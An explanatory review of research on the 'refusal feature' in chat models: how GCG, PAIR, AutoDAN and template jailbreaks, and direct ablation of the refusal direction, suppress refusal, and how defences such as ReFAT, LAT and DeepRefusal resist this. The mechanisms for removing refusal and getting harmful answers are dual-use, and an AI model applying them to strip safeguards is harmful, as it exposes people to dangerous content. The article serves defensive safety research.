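# Do different jailbreaks work by suppressing one refusal feature? The finding of Lei Yu and coauthors

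## Refusal as a direction inside the model

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a change to a prompt that gets a model to answer one anyway. In September 2024, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues reported in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* that four different kinds of jailbreak all work by weakening a single direction in the model's internal activations, which they call the refusal feature. They also proposed a defence, ReFAT, that trains a model to refuse even when the refusal feature is missing. Lei Yu was at the University of Toronto and did the work as an intern at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

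The four attacks appear to have little in common. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes a compliant answer likely when added after the request. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses a second language model to rewrite the request and test it on the target repeatedly until the target complies. AutoDAN runs a genetic search that builds new prompts from those that come closest to producing a harmful answer. The fourth type uses handwritten templates, already in circulation, into which an attacker can insert any request. GCG requires access to the model's weights, while PAIR needs only its answers. If such different attacks all act on the same feature inside the model, a defender could protect that feature instead of countering each new attack separately.

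### Vectors, directions and averages

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. For one token at layer l,

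h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the vector after the layer, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and m(l) is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, which works on the token by itself. The stream does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. In small models the vector may have hundreds of entries, in large ones tens of thousands, so different layers can pass different information along different directions of the same space.

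An activation is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. A direction is a vector u of length 1. The component of an activation h along u is the dot product u·h, and multiplying u by this component gives the projection of h onto u. Much research on model internals assumes that a model encodes a concept as a direction and that the component along this direction measures how strongly the concept is present.

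Difference in means is a simple way to look for such a direction. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations within each set, and subtracts:

r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

Individual prompts vary in topic, length and wording, and averaging removes most of that variation. This leaves whatever systematically differs between the two sets, which may be the concept the researcher had in mind or something correlated with it.

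### The refusal direction

Yu's team started from a result published three months earlier. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied difference in means to 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute directions, and another 32 of each to choose among those directions. They read the activations at the post-instruction tokens, which are the chat-template tokens between the user's instruction and the model's answer.

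Each combination of a layer and a post-instruction token yields its own vector, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates. For each model, Arditi and colleagues chose the vector whose removal most reduced the probability that the answer would open like a refusal. Adding the vector also had to make the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might encode little more than the opening words of a refusal. The chosen vector is the refusal direction. Because they selected it for its effect on refusal in the validation prompts, the evidence that it controls refusal comes from tests on new prompts.

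In the first test, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from the models' activations at every layer and token while the models responded to 100 harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these requests. After the removal, refusal rates fell sharply and the models gave answers that a separate classifier rated unsafe. In the second test, they added the direction at a single layer while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga and answered that yoga can be dangerous.

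Removing the direction did little other damage. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% with the direction permanently removed and 79.9% with it intact. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about conspiracies and stereotypes among other things, fell by a few points in all the model families, perhaps because such questions are similar to those that models refuse.

Removing the refusal direction, however, worked much better in some models than in others. Arditi and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get an answer a judge model rates as harmful, on 159 requests from the HarmBench test set. With their default system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), Qwen 7B reached 79.2%, Llama-2 7B 22.6% and Llama-2 70B 4.4%. Without the system prompt, the two Llama-2 figures rose to 79.9% and 62.9%. So in the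 Llama-2 models, the system prompt can still prevent harmful answers by some means other than the refusal direction.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect, and they acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple interpretation. The uncertainty arises because the harmful prompts used to find the direction were also the ones the models refused. Later studies do separate judging a request harmful from refusing it.

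The direction is also not unique. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal spans a cone with several dimensions, which contains infinitely many directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Several pairs were close to perpendicular. However, steering with any of the 11 directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. One direction can be enough to control refusal, but several others would also work, and a measurement along just one may miss part of what an attack does.

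### What one adversarial suffix did

Arditi and colleagues also made a first attempt to connect the refusal direction to a jailbreak, using one model, Qwen 1.8B, and one adversarial suffix that worked on it. They collected 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix served as a control, because any added text changes the activations somewhat. At the last token before the answer, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain requests, and still did with the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, they pointed along it only about as much as the activations for harmless requests did.

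Arditi and colleagues then traced where the refusal signal was lost. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its attention weights, which sum to 1, set how much it takes from each. They projected the output of every head onto the refusal direction and picked out the eight heads that contributed most to it on harmful requests. These heads normally take information from the request's tokens. When the adversarial suffix was added, their attention shifted from the request to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction shrank. On this account, the harmful words are still in the prompt, but much less of the refusal signal they would trigger reaches the position where the answer begins.

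Research in 2025 found that the GCG attack works through the flow of information from its suffix to the last chat-template tokens. Suffixes that work on more requests were found to hijack this flow more strongly. Countering the hijacking at least halved the attack's success, with minimal loss of the model's usefulness.

One suffix on one small model is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general, a limitation that Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. A gibberish suffix might capture attention in a way that a fluent rewrite or a role-play template does not. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) have since examined this in *Attention Slipping*, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They divided the attention that the harmful request receives under attack by the attention it receives alone. During a GCG search on Gemma2-9B, the median of this ratio across heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about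 0.3. The suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so the fall was not just dilution from a longer prompt. The ratio also fell under AutoDAN and under many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with earlier examples of compliance. These two attacks had no natural path from failure to success, so Hu and colleagues made one by masking part of the finished attack text with placeholders and restoring it step by step.

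*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, an ICML 2026 paper, links the shift of attention away from the request to a weaker refusal direction, which the shift alone does not establish. The link holds for adversarial suffixes across several models and attack methods. These suffixes tend to create attention sinks, tokens that draw disproportionate attention from the tokens after them, and the sinks reduce the residual stream's alignment with the refusal direction layer by layer. Amplifying the sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and damping it cut success by up to 84%. This evidence covers only suffixes. In 2024, Yu and colleagues had studied whether rewritten prompts, genetic search and hand-written templates also act on the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

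### Refusal feature ablation

The earlier method selected one vector per model. Yu and colleagues instead computed a vector at each layer, the difference between the mean activations for 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions at the last token of the user's turn. Together, these vectors make up the refusal feature.

They also changed what removal means. Let u be the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Arditi and colleagues set an activation's component along it to zero:

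h′ = h − (u·h)u

Yu and colleagues, with u now the unit vector for the layer in question, set the component to its average on harmless prompts. If m is that average, refusal feature ablation (RFA) is

h′ = h − (u·h)u + m·u

The last term matters when harmless prompts' components along the direction are not near zero, as in Llama-3-8B. Suppose harmless prompts averaged −3 and harmful ones 2. Setting a harmful prompt's component to zero would leave it closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one, so the model might still refuse. Zero might also be a value that real prompts hardly ever produce, which could make later layers behave unpredictably. Yu and colleagues saw a marked loss of performance when they tried zeroing in early small-scale trials. They suggest that Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem because harmless prompts are much closer to zero in Gemma 2B, one of the models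 in the earlier study.

That can hardly be the whole explanation, because Arditi and colleagues also zeroed the direction in Llama-3 8B, and the model answered harmful requests coherently and kept its benchmark scores. The choice of vector may explain the difference. Arditi's team removed a single vector, screened for few side effects, while the other team removed a separate, unscreened vector at every layer.

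Evidence beyond Llama-3 also supports using a reference point other than zero. Two months after Yu's team, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argued in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that there is no natural reason for zero to mean "no refusal", because typical activations often lie far from the origin. Their steering formula starts from the harmless average and adds an adjustable amount of the refusal vector. When that amount is zero, the formula is the same as RFA. The clearest evidence came from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model rather than a transformer. Zeroing the component along the refusal direction made the model produce nonsense, while moving that component to the harmless average stopped the refusals and kept the text fluent.

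For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and the refusal direction is u = (1, 0). An activation's first coordinate is then its component along u, and the second holds everything else. Suppose also that a harmful prompt's activation is (6, 2), and that activations for harmless prompts have an average component of m = 1 along u.

- The component of the harmful prompt is u·h = 6 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 6.
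- Zeroing subtracts 6 × (1, 0) and gives (0, 2).
- RFA subtracts the same amount, then adds 1 × (1, 0), and gives (1, 2).

Both operations leave the second coordinate at 2, so they preserve whatever the model has encoded there about the content of the request. Along the refusal direction, RFA moves the harmful prompt to the position of the average harmless prompt, while zeroing moves it one unit past that point.

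## Measuring where jailbreaks move a prompt

Refusal feature ablation edits a model's activations directly, while a jailbreak changes only the prompt. To test whether the two have the same effect inside the model, Yu and colleagues measured how jailbreaks that succeeded moved a request's activations and compared that movement with the refusal feature.

### The adversarial shift

Yu and coauthors drew the 500 harmful instructions for the refusal feature from the AdvBench dataset and the 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. They took 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and attacked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with each of the four methods, which makes 12 pairings of model and attack. For PAIR, they used the open model Mixtral-8x7B to rewrite the requests instead of the usual GPT-4, and saw no significant change in how often the attack worked. For each pairing, they kept only the requests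 whose attacked version got an answer that HarmBench's classifier labeled harmful.

Each remaining request has a plain version and a jailbroken version. The adversarial shift at layer l is the difference between their average activations at the last token of the user's turn:

s(l) = (average activation on the jailbroken versions) − (average activation on the plain versions)

This is also the average distance and direction that a single request moves. The reversed refusal feature, −r, points from the harmful average to the harmless one. Cosine similarity measures how closely the shift follows it:

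cosine = s·(−r) / (‖s‖ ‖r‖)

where ‖s‖ and ‖r‖ are the lengths of the two vectors.

In the earlier example, the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a harmful prompt's activation is (6, 2). Suppose a jailbreak moves this activation to (2, 5).

- The shift is (2, 5) − (6, 2) = (−4, 3), and its length is √(16 + 9) = 5.
- Its dot product with the reversed direction, (−1, 0), is 4.
- The cosine is 4/5 = 0.8.

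The squared length of the shift is 25. Movement along the refusal direction contributes 16 of this, or 64%, and movement elsewhere contributes the other 9. The share along the refusal direction always equals the cosine squared. RFA moved the same prompt to (1, 2), a shift of (−5, 0), which has a cosine of exactly 1.

### How closely the shifts follow the refusal feature

For all four attacks and all three models, Yu and colleagues found that the shift aligned with the reversed refusal feature significantly better than chance. They plotted the cosine for each layer but gave no table, so exact values are hard to recover. The axes for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B are marked every 0.1 and end before 0.6, so those models' cosines must be below 0.6. Gemma-7B's axis goes up to at least 0.8, which suggests closer alignment in that model.

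In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the cosine is below 0.6, so less than 36% of the average shift's squared length lies along the refusal feature. Some of the remaining shift presumably reflects the new text in the prompt and has nothing to do with refusal, but some could affect refusal too. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that two perpendicular directions can still interact when a researcher intervenes on one of them, so the cosine alone cannot show that the rest of the shift is irrelevant.

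The shifts produced by the four attacks may also resemble one another less than they resemble the reversed refusal feature. If two shifts each have a cosine of 0.5 with the reversed feature, their cosine with each other can be anything from −0.5 to 1, and it would be 0.25 if the rest of their movement were unrelated. Yu and colleagues compared each attack with the refusal feature but not with the other attacks. Their measurements therefore support the claim that the shifts share a component, which is weaker than the claim that the attacks share a mechanism.

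Cosine similarity also ignores distance. An attack that moved the example prompt from (6, 2) only to (5.6, 2.3) would produce a shift of (−0.4, 0.3), again with a cosine of 0.8, but would barely change the prompt's component along the refusal direction. The claim that an attack ablates the feature is about how far that component falls, so the cosines cannot support it.

The alignment is missing in the earliest layers, an exception that Yu and colleagues note but do not explain. One likely reason is that little information from the rest of the prompt has reached the last token by then, so harmful and harmless prompts hardly differ there. In the plots for Llama-3-8B, the activations spread over roughly 0.25 units at the first layer and 8 units at layer 16. Yet the plain and jailbroken versions of a request already start to separate in early layers, so some of the movement that a jailbreak causes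 seems to come before any movement towards the harmless side.

### Chance as a standard of comparison

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any systematic relation between two vectors will be stronger than expected by chance. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B represent each token with 4,096 numbers. The squared cosines between a vector and 4,096 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096. The typical cosine between two random directions is the square root of that, 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 would be six times as large, but only 1% of the shift's squared length would lie along the refusal feature.

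Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so unrelated changes to a prompt can have cosines well above 0.016. Yu and colleagues' baseline partly accounts for this because they built it from real activations. They pooled the harmful and harmless instructions, split the pool at random into two groups, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a random direction.

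This baseline is still easy to beat. With 500 instructions in each group, the proportions of harmful ones will typically differ by only about three percentage points. Nearly all of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts then cancels out, leaving mostly sampling noise, which is as likely to point one way as the other. A harder test would use directions that separate real kinds of prompts, such as long from short or stories from plain commands. If jailbreaks moved requests just as closely along one of those directions, their alignment with the refusal feature would be much less informative.

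### The two-dimensional plots

Yu and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. They computed the first two directions from the harmful and harmless instructions, then projected those instructions and both versions of the attacked requests onto the resulting plane. In the plot for layer 16 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, the arrow for each attack's average shift points in much the same direction as the arrow from the harmful average to the harmless one.

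The plots for other layers and models show where the jailbroken requests end up, which the cosines do not. In the upper layers, these requests move progressively closer to the cluster of Alpaca instructions. This is better evidence of a weakened refusal feature than the arrows are, because Yu and colleagues adjusted the arrows' lengths to make the plots easier to read. But they did not calculate how much of the gap between the harmful and harmless averages each attack closes.

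Projecting the activations onto this plane also makes the alignment look closer than it is. Suppose the example has a third dimension, and the jailbreak moves the prompt by 12 along it. The full shift is then (−4, 3, 12), which has length 13, and its cosine with the reversed direction is 4/13, or about 0.31. A plot of the first two dimensions still shows the shift as (−4, 3), with a cosine of 0.8. The cosine is inflated in this way whenever the plane contains the refusal feature, and a plane chosen to fit harmful and harmless prompts will nearly contain it.

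### Missing comparisons

A jailbreak that rewrites a request may make it longer, and one that uses a role-play template may turn a command into a story. Either change could move the prompt's activation away from the cluster of plain harmful commands, whether or not the model complies. Arditi and colleagues controlled for this in their test of one suffix by comparing it with a random suffix of the same length. Yu and colleagues had no equivalent control for any of their four attacks. They could have reworded the same requests without trying to get round the model's safeguards, and put harmless requests into the handwritten templates. If the harmless requests moved in the same direction, the shift would come from the template and not depend on whether the request was harmful.

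They also left out the attacks that failed. Comparing these with the successful ones would have taken little extra work, because most attacks on Llama-3-8B failed and there were plenty of examples. If the failed attacks stayed high along the refusal feature while the successful ones dropped, that would be good evidence that the drop matters. If both dropped equally, something else would have to explain why only some attacks worked.

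The selection may also have included requests that needed no jailbreak. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the only rule for keeping a request was that its attacked version succeeded, and in the paper's main tests Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to about 41% of requests with no attack. Requests that the model already answered would probably have a weak refusal feature from the start, leaving less for a jailbreak to suppress. Including them would tend to make the measured alignment too low, so support for the hypothesis may well be stronger than the measurement suggests.

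Averaging is a more serious problem for a claim about a universal mechanism. Suppose one jailbroken request shifts by (−8, 0) and another by (0, 6). Their average is (−4, 3), the same shift as in the example, with a cosine of 0.8. Yet the second request got past the model's safeguards without moving along the refusal direction at all. The 99% confidence bands around the published cosines do not rule this out, because a confidence interval shows how precisely an average is known and gives little information about how much individual requests vary. The two-dimensional plots do show individual requests, but Yu and colleagues did not count how many moved towards the harmless cluster.

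Some of the averages may rest on very few requests. AutoDAN's success rate on the unmodified Llama-3-8B was 2.07% in the paper's main results, which would be about 8 requests out of 400. With so few, one or two unusual requests could noticeably change the direction of the average. On Mistral-7B, each attack would have succeeded on more than 250. These counts are estimates because the main results come from a mixture of HarmBench and AdvBench requests and average the verdicts of three judge models. The preprint and the ICLR version contain the same geometric analysis, and neither gives the number of successful jailbreaks behind each curve or compares the successful jailbreaks with failed attacks or harmless rewrites.

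Even with all these controls, alignment with the refusal feature would not confirm Yu and colleagues' interpretation that the shift makes a malicious request look more benign. The feature, like Arditi and colleagues' direction, may mix harm with refusal, so a jailbreak that weakened either one could produce a similar shift. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) separates the two in a pair of open chat models using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of learned features. The study found distinct sets of features for harm and refusal, with the harm features helping to activate the refusal ones. The jailbreaks it examined worked by suppressing specific features related to refusal.

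## Restoring the feature, and training without it

The cosines show that successful jailbreaks tend to move a prompt against the refusal feature, but another change in the prompt could be making the model comply. Yu and colleagues therefore reset the feature to its usual level in jailbroken prompts and checked whether the jailbreaks still worked.

### Restoration

Let h be the activation of a jailbroken prompt, and let M be the average component along u of the original harmful prompts, before any attack. Restoration is

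h′ = h − (u·h)u + M·u

This is the RFA formula with the harmful average M in place of the harmless average m. In the running example, the jailbreak moved a prompt from (6, 2) to (2, 5). If M is 6, restoration subtracts 2 × (1, 0), giving (0, 5), and then adds 6 × (1, 0), giving (6, 5). This returns the component along the refusal direction to its old value but leaves the second coordinate at 5, so the jailbreak's other changes remain. If those changes were enough to get a harmful answer, the jailbreak would still work.

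Restoring the feature sharply reduced the success of all four attacks, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it effectively disables them. They show the reductions in a bar chart without printed numbers. On Llama-3-8B, the success rates of AutoDAN and the handwritten templates could not fall far because they were already low. In the paper's main results, these attacks succeeded on about 2% and 7% of requests, respectively, while the same model gave harmful answers to 10.4% with no attack.

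The test shows that these jailbreaks fail when the refusal feature is high. However, raising the feature may make a model refuse any request it would otherwise answer. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction, and restoration does almost the same thing to a jailbroken prompt. In the example, adding the difference in means to an average harmless prompt raises its component from 1 to 6, while restoration raises the jailbroken prompt's from 2 to 6. If an increase of about that size makes a model refuse a question about yoga, it might block a jailbreak however the jailbreak works.

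Restoring the feature also can't show that lowering it was enough on its own. A jailbreak might need both of its changes, the fall from 6 to 2 and the rise from 2 to 5, in which case undoing either one would stop it. RFA tests this better because it lowers the feature and leaves the rest alone. It raised the rate of harmful answers from 10.4% to 53.3% in Llama-3-8B, from 41.1% to 85.6% in Mistral-7B and from 28.7% to 92.8% in Gemma-7B. Lowering the feature is therefore often enough, though Llama-3-8B still gave no harmful answer to almost half of the requests.

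Yu and colleagues checked for side effects. A model that refused everything would do badly on MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers on a ten-point scale. Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score fell from 7.24 to 7.07, and its MMLU score fell from 65.9 to 65.5. The other two models' scores changed about as little.

It is unclear which intervention these scores describe. In the text, Yu and colleagues cite the restoration formula and say that the intervention fixes the model's caution at a relatively high level. However, their table labels the intervention RFA, which lowers the feature and should hardly affect answers to harmless questions anyway. Their chart of attack success also labels the restored runs "With RFA", so they may have used one name for both operations. If the scores come from restoration, they are good evidence that it doesn't cause blanket refusal, but they are hard to reconcile with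 the refusals that Arditi and colleagues induced. If the scores come from RFA, they don't answer the objection.

### The worst-case claim

In adversarial training, developers usually search for the change that does the most to break a model's safeguards, then train the model to withstand it. The search takes a lot of compute. Yu and colleagues argue that developers can skip it because RFA already comes close to the worst possible change to the activations.

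To support this, Yu and coauthors took HarmBench requests that each model refused and added a vector of length 1 to the residual stream at every layer. They tried 99 random vectors and the refusal feature, and ranked all 100 by how much each lowered a safety score. Refusal features computed at the last few layers ranked close to the worst case.

Random vectors are a weak baseline. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B, the best-aligned of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with any given direction. If the damage from a small change is proportional to its cosine with the most damaging direction, a vector with a cosine of 0.1 would usually do more damage than any of the 99, but only a tenth of the damage possible. A vector found by gradient search would have been a much stronger baseline, and other adversarial training methods already compute such vectors.

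The printed formulas have a separate problem. The safety score is

z = log p(refusal) / log p(compliance)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to a sample answer of that kind. Probabilities are below 1, so both logarithms are negative, and the ratio runs the wrong way. With base-10 logarithms:

- If the refusal has probability 0.1 and the compliant answer 0.001, then z = (−1)/(−3), or about 0.33.
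- If the probabilities are the other way round, z = (−3)/(−1) = 3.

The safer model gets the lower score. The ranking formula also adds the refusal feature to the activations, which should make refusal more likely, whereas an attack would subtract it.

These two errors cancel out in the ranking. Adding the feature makes refusal more likely, which lowers the printed score and puts the feature near the top. An experiment run exactly as printed would therefore show that the feature is good at causing refusal, not at breaking it. The actual code may use a correct score and subtract the feature, in which case the ranking means what Yu and colleagues say it does. The high ranks fit either version, so only the code could settle which one was run. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, report that ReFAT has no official implementation.

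### How ReFAT works

ReFAT's training data are 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, 5,000 harmless conversations, and 150 harmless requests that look risky. The loss has three parts:

loss = −½ · average log p(refusal | harmful request, feature removed)
− ½ · average log p(refusal | harmful request, feature intact)
− average log p(helpful answer | harmless request)

Training removes the feature from the harmful batch at about half of the steps, chosen at random. The removal covers roughly the last three quarters of the layers. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

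Fine-tuning changes the model's activations, so a refusal feature computed at the start would soon be out of date. Yu and colleagues recompute it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. With a batch size of 32, this adds two forward passes every four steps, so each step averages 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass, compared with 1 of each in ordinary fine-tuning.

The paper is unclear about how training removes the feature, so anyone reimplementing ReFAT has to choose between two versions. The printed loss subtracts the whole difference-in-means vector. If the harmful and harmless averages along the refusal direction are 6 and 1, this moves the example prompt from (6, 2) to (1, 2), where RFA would also put it. But the text describes RFA with its last term dropped to save computation, which would move the prompt to (0, 2).

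### What the training results imply

If a model that can refuse without the feature also resists the four jailbreaks, that is indirect evidence that the jailbreaks work by suppressing the feature. Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with four other kinds of training. Ordinary refusal training uses the same data but never removes the feature. R2D2 runs GCG during training and teaches the model to refuse the resulting prompts. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses gradients to find harmful changes to the token embeddings, and latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same in the residual stream. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B in percent and the number of forward and backward passes per training step.

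| Training | No attack | RFA | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Templates | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.07 | 7.13 | – |
| Refusal training | 4.91 | 50.8 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.45 | 7.22 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 4.77 | 43.9 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.30 | 6.27 | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 7.39 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.77 | 7.98 | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 3.25 | 45.0 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 11 / 11 |
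| ReFAT | 7.60 | 10.4 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 5.54 | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT halved the success rate of GCG, from 27.1% to 13.3%, and cut PAIR's from 29.9% to 11.5% and RFA's from 53.3% to 10.4%. Plain refusal training on the same data barely changed any of the three, so the gain comes from removing the feature during training. General ability declined only slightly, with MMLU falling from 65.9 to 65.2. GCG's success rate also fell in Mistral-7B, from 63.5% to 16.6%, and in Gemma-7B, from 61.4% to 11.6%. On Gemma-7B, however, the handwritten templates succeeded 9.9% of the time after either ReFAT or plain refusal training, so removing the feature made no difference against them.

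These results still do not establish how the attacks work. Training against one kind of disturbance often helps against others, and Yu and colleagues did not remove a different direction for comparison.

LAT directly challenges the shared mechanism because a model trained with it can resist GCG without resisting ablation. LAT lowered GCG's success rate to 9.06%, further than ReFAT did, yet the LAT-trained model still gave harmful answers to 45.0% of requests under RFA. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a wider gap for LAT on Llama-3-8B, where GCG succeeded 2.0% of the time and removing the refusal direction succeeded 91.0% of the time.

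A defender of the shared mechanism could reply that direct ablation is a stronger attack than any prompt. RFA was the most successful attack on all three undefended models. It resets the feature at every layer, while a prompt can lower it only through the model's own computation. LAT may make the feature harder for a prompt to lower without helping the model once the feature is gone. Measuring the feature in an LAT-trained model under GCG would test this explanation, but Yu and colleagues do not report doing so.

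After ReFAT, some GCG attacks still succeeded with suffixes that led the model to answer in Italian or colloquial English. Yu and colleagues suggest that such prompts are too different from the plain English instructions used to compute the refusal feature, and recommend computing it from more varied ones. They give only two examples, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 13.3% this explains.

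Removing the feature with RFA still changed how the ReFAT-trained Llama began its answers. The model often opened with a friendly remark, as the original model did under RFA, but declined a sentence later.

### DeepRefusal and the gap between GCG and ablation

Xie and colleagues' own defence, DeepRefusal, also trains under ablation, but it computes one refusal direction in advance and keeps it fixed. During training it removes that direction at random layers and tokens, each with probability 0.5. It also trains the model to recover when its response already starts with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. On Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal cut the success rate of GCG from 24.0% to 2.0% and that of ablation from 92.5% to 0.2%.

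Their tests of the separate ingredients say more about the mechanism:

- With ablation but no harmful openings, removing the refusal direction succeeded 0.0% of the time and GCG 50.0%.
- With harmful openings but no ablation, removing the direction succeeded 77.7% of the time and GCG again 50.0%.

The ablation-only model shows the opposite pattern to the LAT-trained one. It withstands ablation of its refusal direction, even when the attacker recomputes that direction on the trained model, but GCG still breaks it half the time. If GCG were only a weaker way of removing that direction, a model that withstands removal would also withstand GCG. GCG must therefore do something more, at least in this retrained model. Xie and colleagues ran GCG on no more than 100 requests, but a gap of 50 points is too large to attribute to sampling error.

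When harmful requests were translated into five languages, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to between 20% and 29% of them before DeepRefusal training and to less than 1% afterwards. This test did not include GCG suffixes that switch the language of the answer, so it does not show that DeepRefusal closes the gap Yu and colleagues found.

### Attempts to repeat ReFAT

Xie and colleagues tested a version of DeepRefusal that recomputes the directions during training, as Yu and colleagues did, but they did not run ReFAT itself. This version did much worse than the one with a fixed direction. GCG succeeded against it 14.0% of the time and ablation 75.8%. They found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often could not both cause refusal when added and stop it when removed.

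Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its reported results. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used ReFAT's published settings to retrain it on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They rated harm from 0 to 1. On Qwen2.5-7B, ReFAT reduced harm under ablation only from 0.801 to 0.734. Under affine concept editing, which moves the feature to its harmless average as RFA does, harm rose from 0.576 to 0.769. ReFAT scored below the undefended model on five of the eight models in an overall measure of harm, answer quality and general ability.

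Brugere and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and Yu and colleagues had tuned ReFAT's settings on other models. The attacks in this comparison edit the model's weights or force its answer to begin a certain way, and none rewrites the request. The results therefore cast doubt on how widely ReFAT protects against ablation, but are less relevant to whether it stops jailbreaks.

### Training more than one direction

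Coalson and Hong found that six kinds of jailbreak all weakened a shared refusal direction in the undefended models they studied, by up to 83%. They then trained models to have several refusal directions instead of protecting that one. Their method finds a refusal direction, removes it along with all those found earlier, and trains the model to refuse without them. It repeats this ten times.

In the resulting Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions together raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. When each round of training removed only the newest direction, removing all ten afterwards raised the rate to 97%, apparently because the model had kept relying on directions from earlier rounds.

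The attacks also affected the new directions differently. GCG weakened each of the first five by 10–15%, while AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first two by 53–58% and the next three by 25–45%. The attacks all still tended to suppress refusal, but they no longer looked alike when measured along more than one direction.

Across five models and six attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.6% with the method, 3.3% with DeepRefusal and 2.1% with LAT. The difference from LAT was not statistically significant. LAT does not specifically target the refusal direction, so good protection against jailbreaks evidently does not require training with that direction ablated.

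*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on refusals with more varied opening words. This spread refusal over more directions and made removing a single direction less effective at suppressing refusal.

Adversarial training can also change what the refusal direction does. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Mistral-7B through 500 steps of R2D2 adversarial training. At steps 50 and 100, a fixed set of GCG attacks never succeeded, but the model also refused every harmless request in XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look risky. By step 500, it refused 22.8% of those requests, and GCG attacks made for that version of the model succeeded 61.3% of the time.

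Meanwhile, the best direction for controlling refusal without disturbing harmless prompts moved from layers 23–24 to the first layer. Refusal did not spread over more dimensions. At step 500, removing the three main directions there raised refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 22.8% to 96.8%, the opposite of the usual effect, and the fixed GCG attacks stopped working. Lan and colleagues studied one model and did not test ReFAT. Still, if training can reverse the effect of removing such directions, a defended model's response to ablation may not reliably show how jailbreaks worked on the original.

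## Later studies of models under attack

The refusal feature may represent both the harmfulness of a request and the model's refusal of it, so Yu and colleagues' results do not show which of the two a jailbreak weakens. Later studies measured them separately.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed that chat models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the prompt lacked its post-instruction tokens. This suggested that refusal partly forms at those tokens, after the model has processed the whole request. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last post-instruction token, just before the answer begins.

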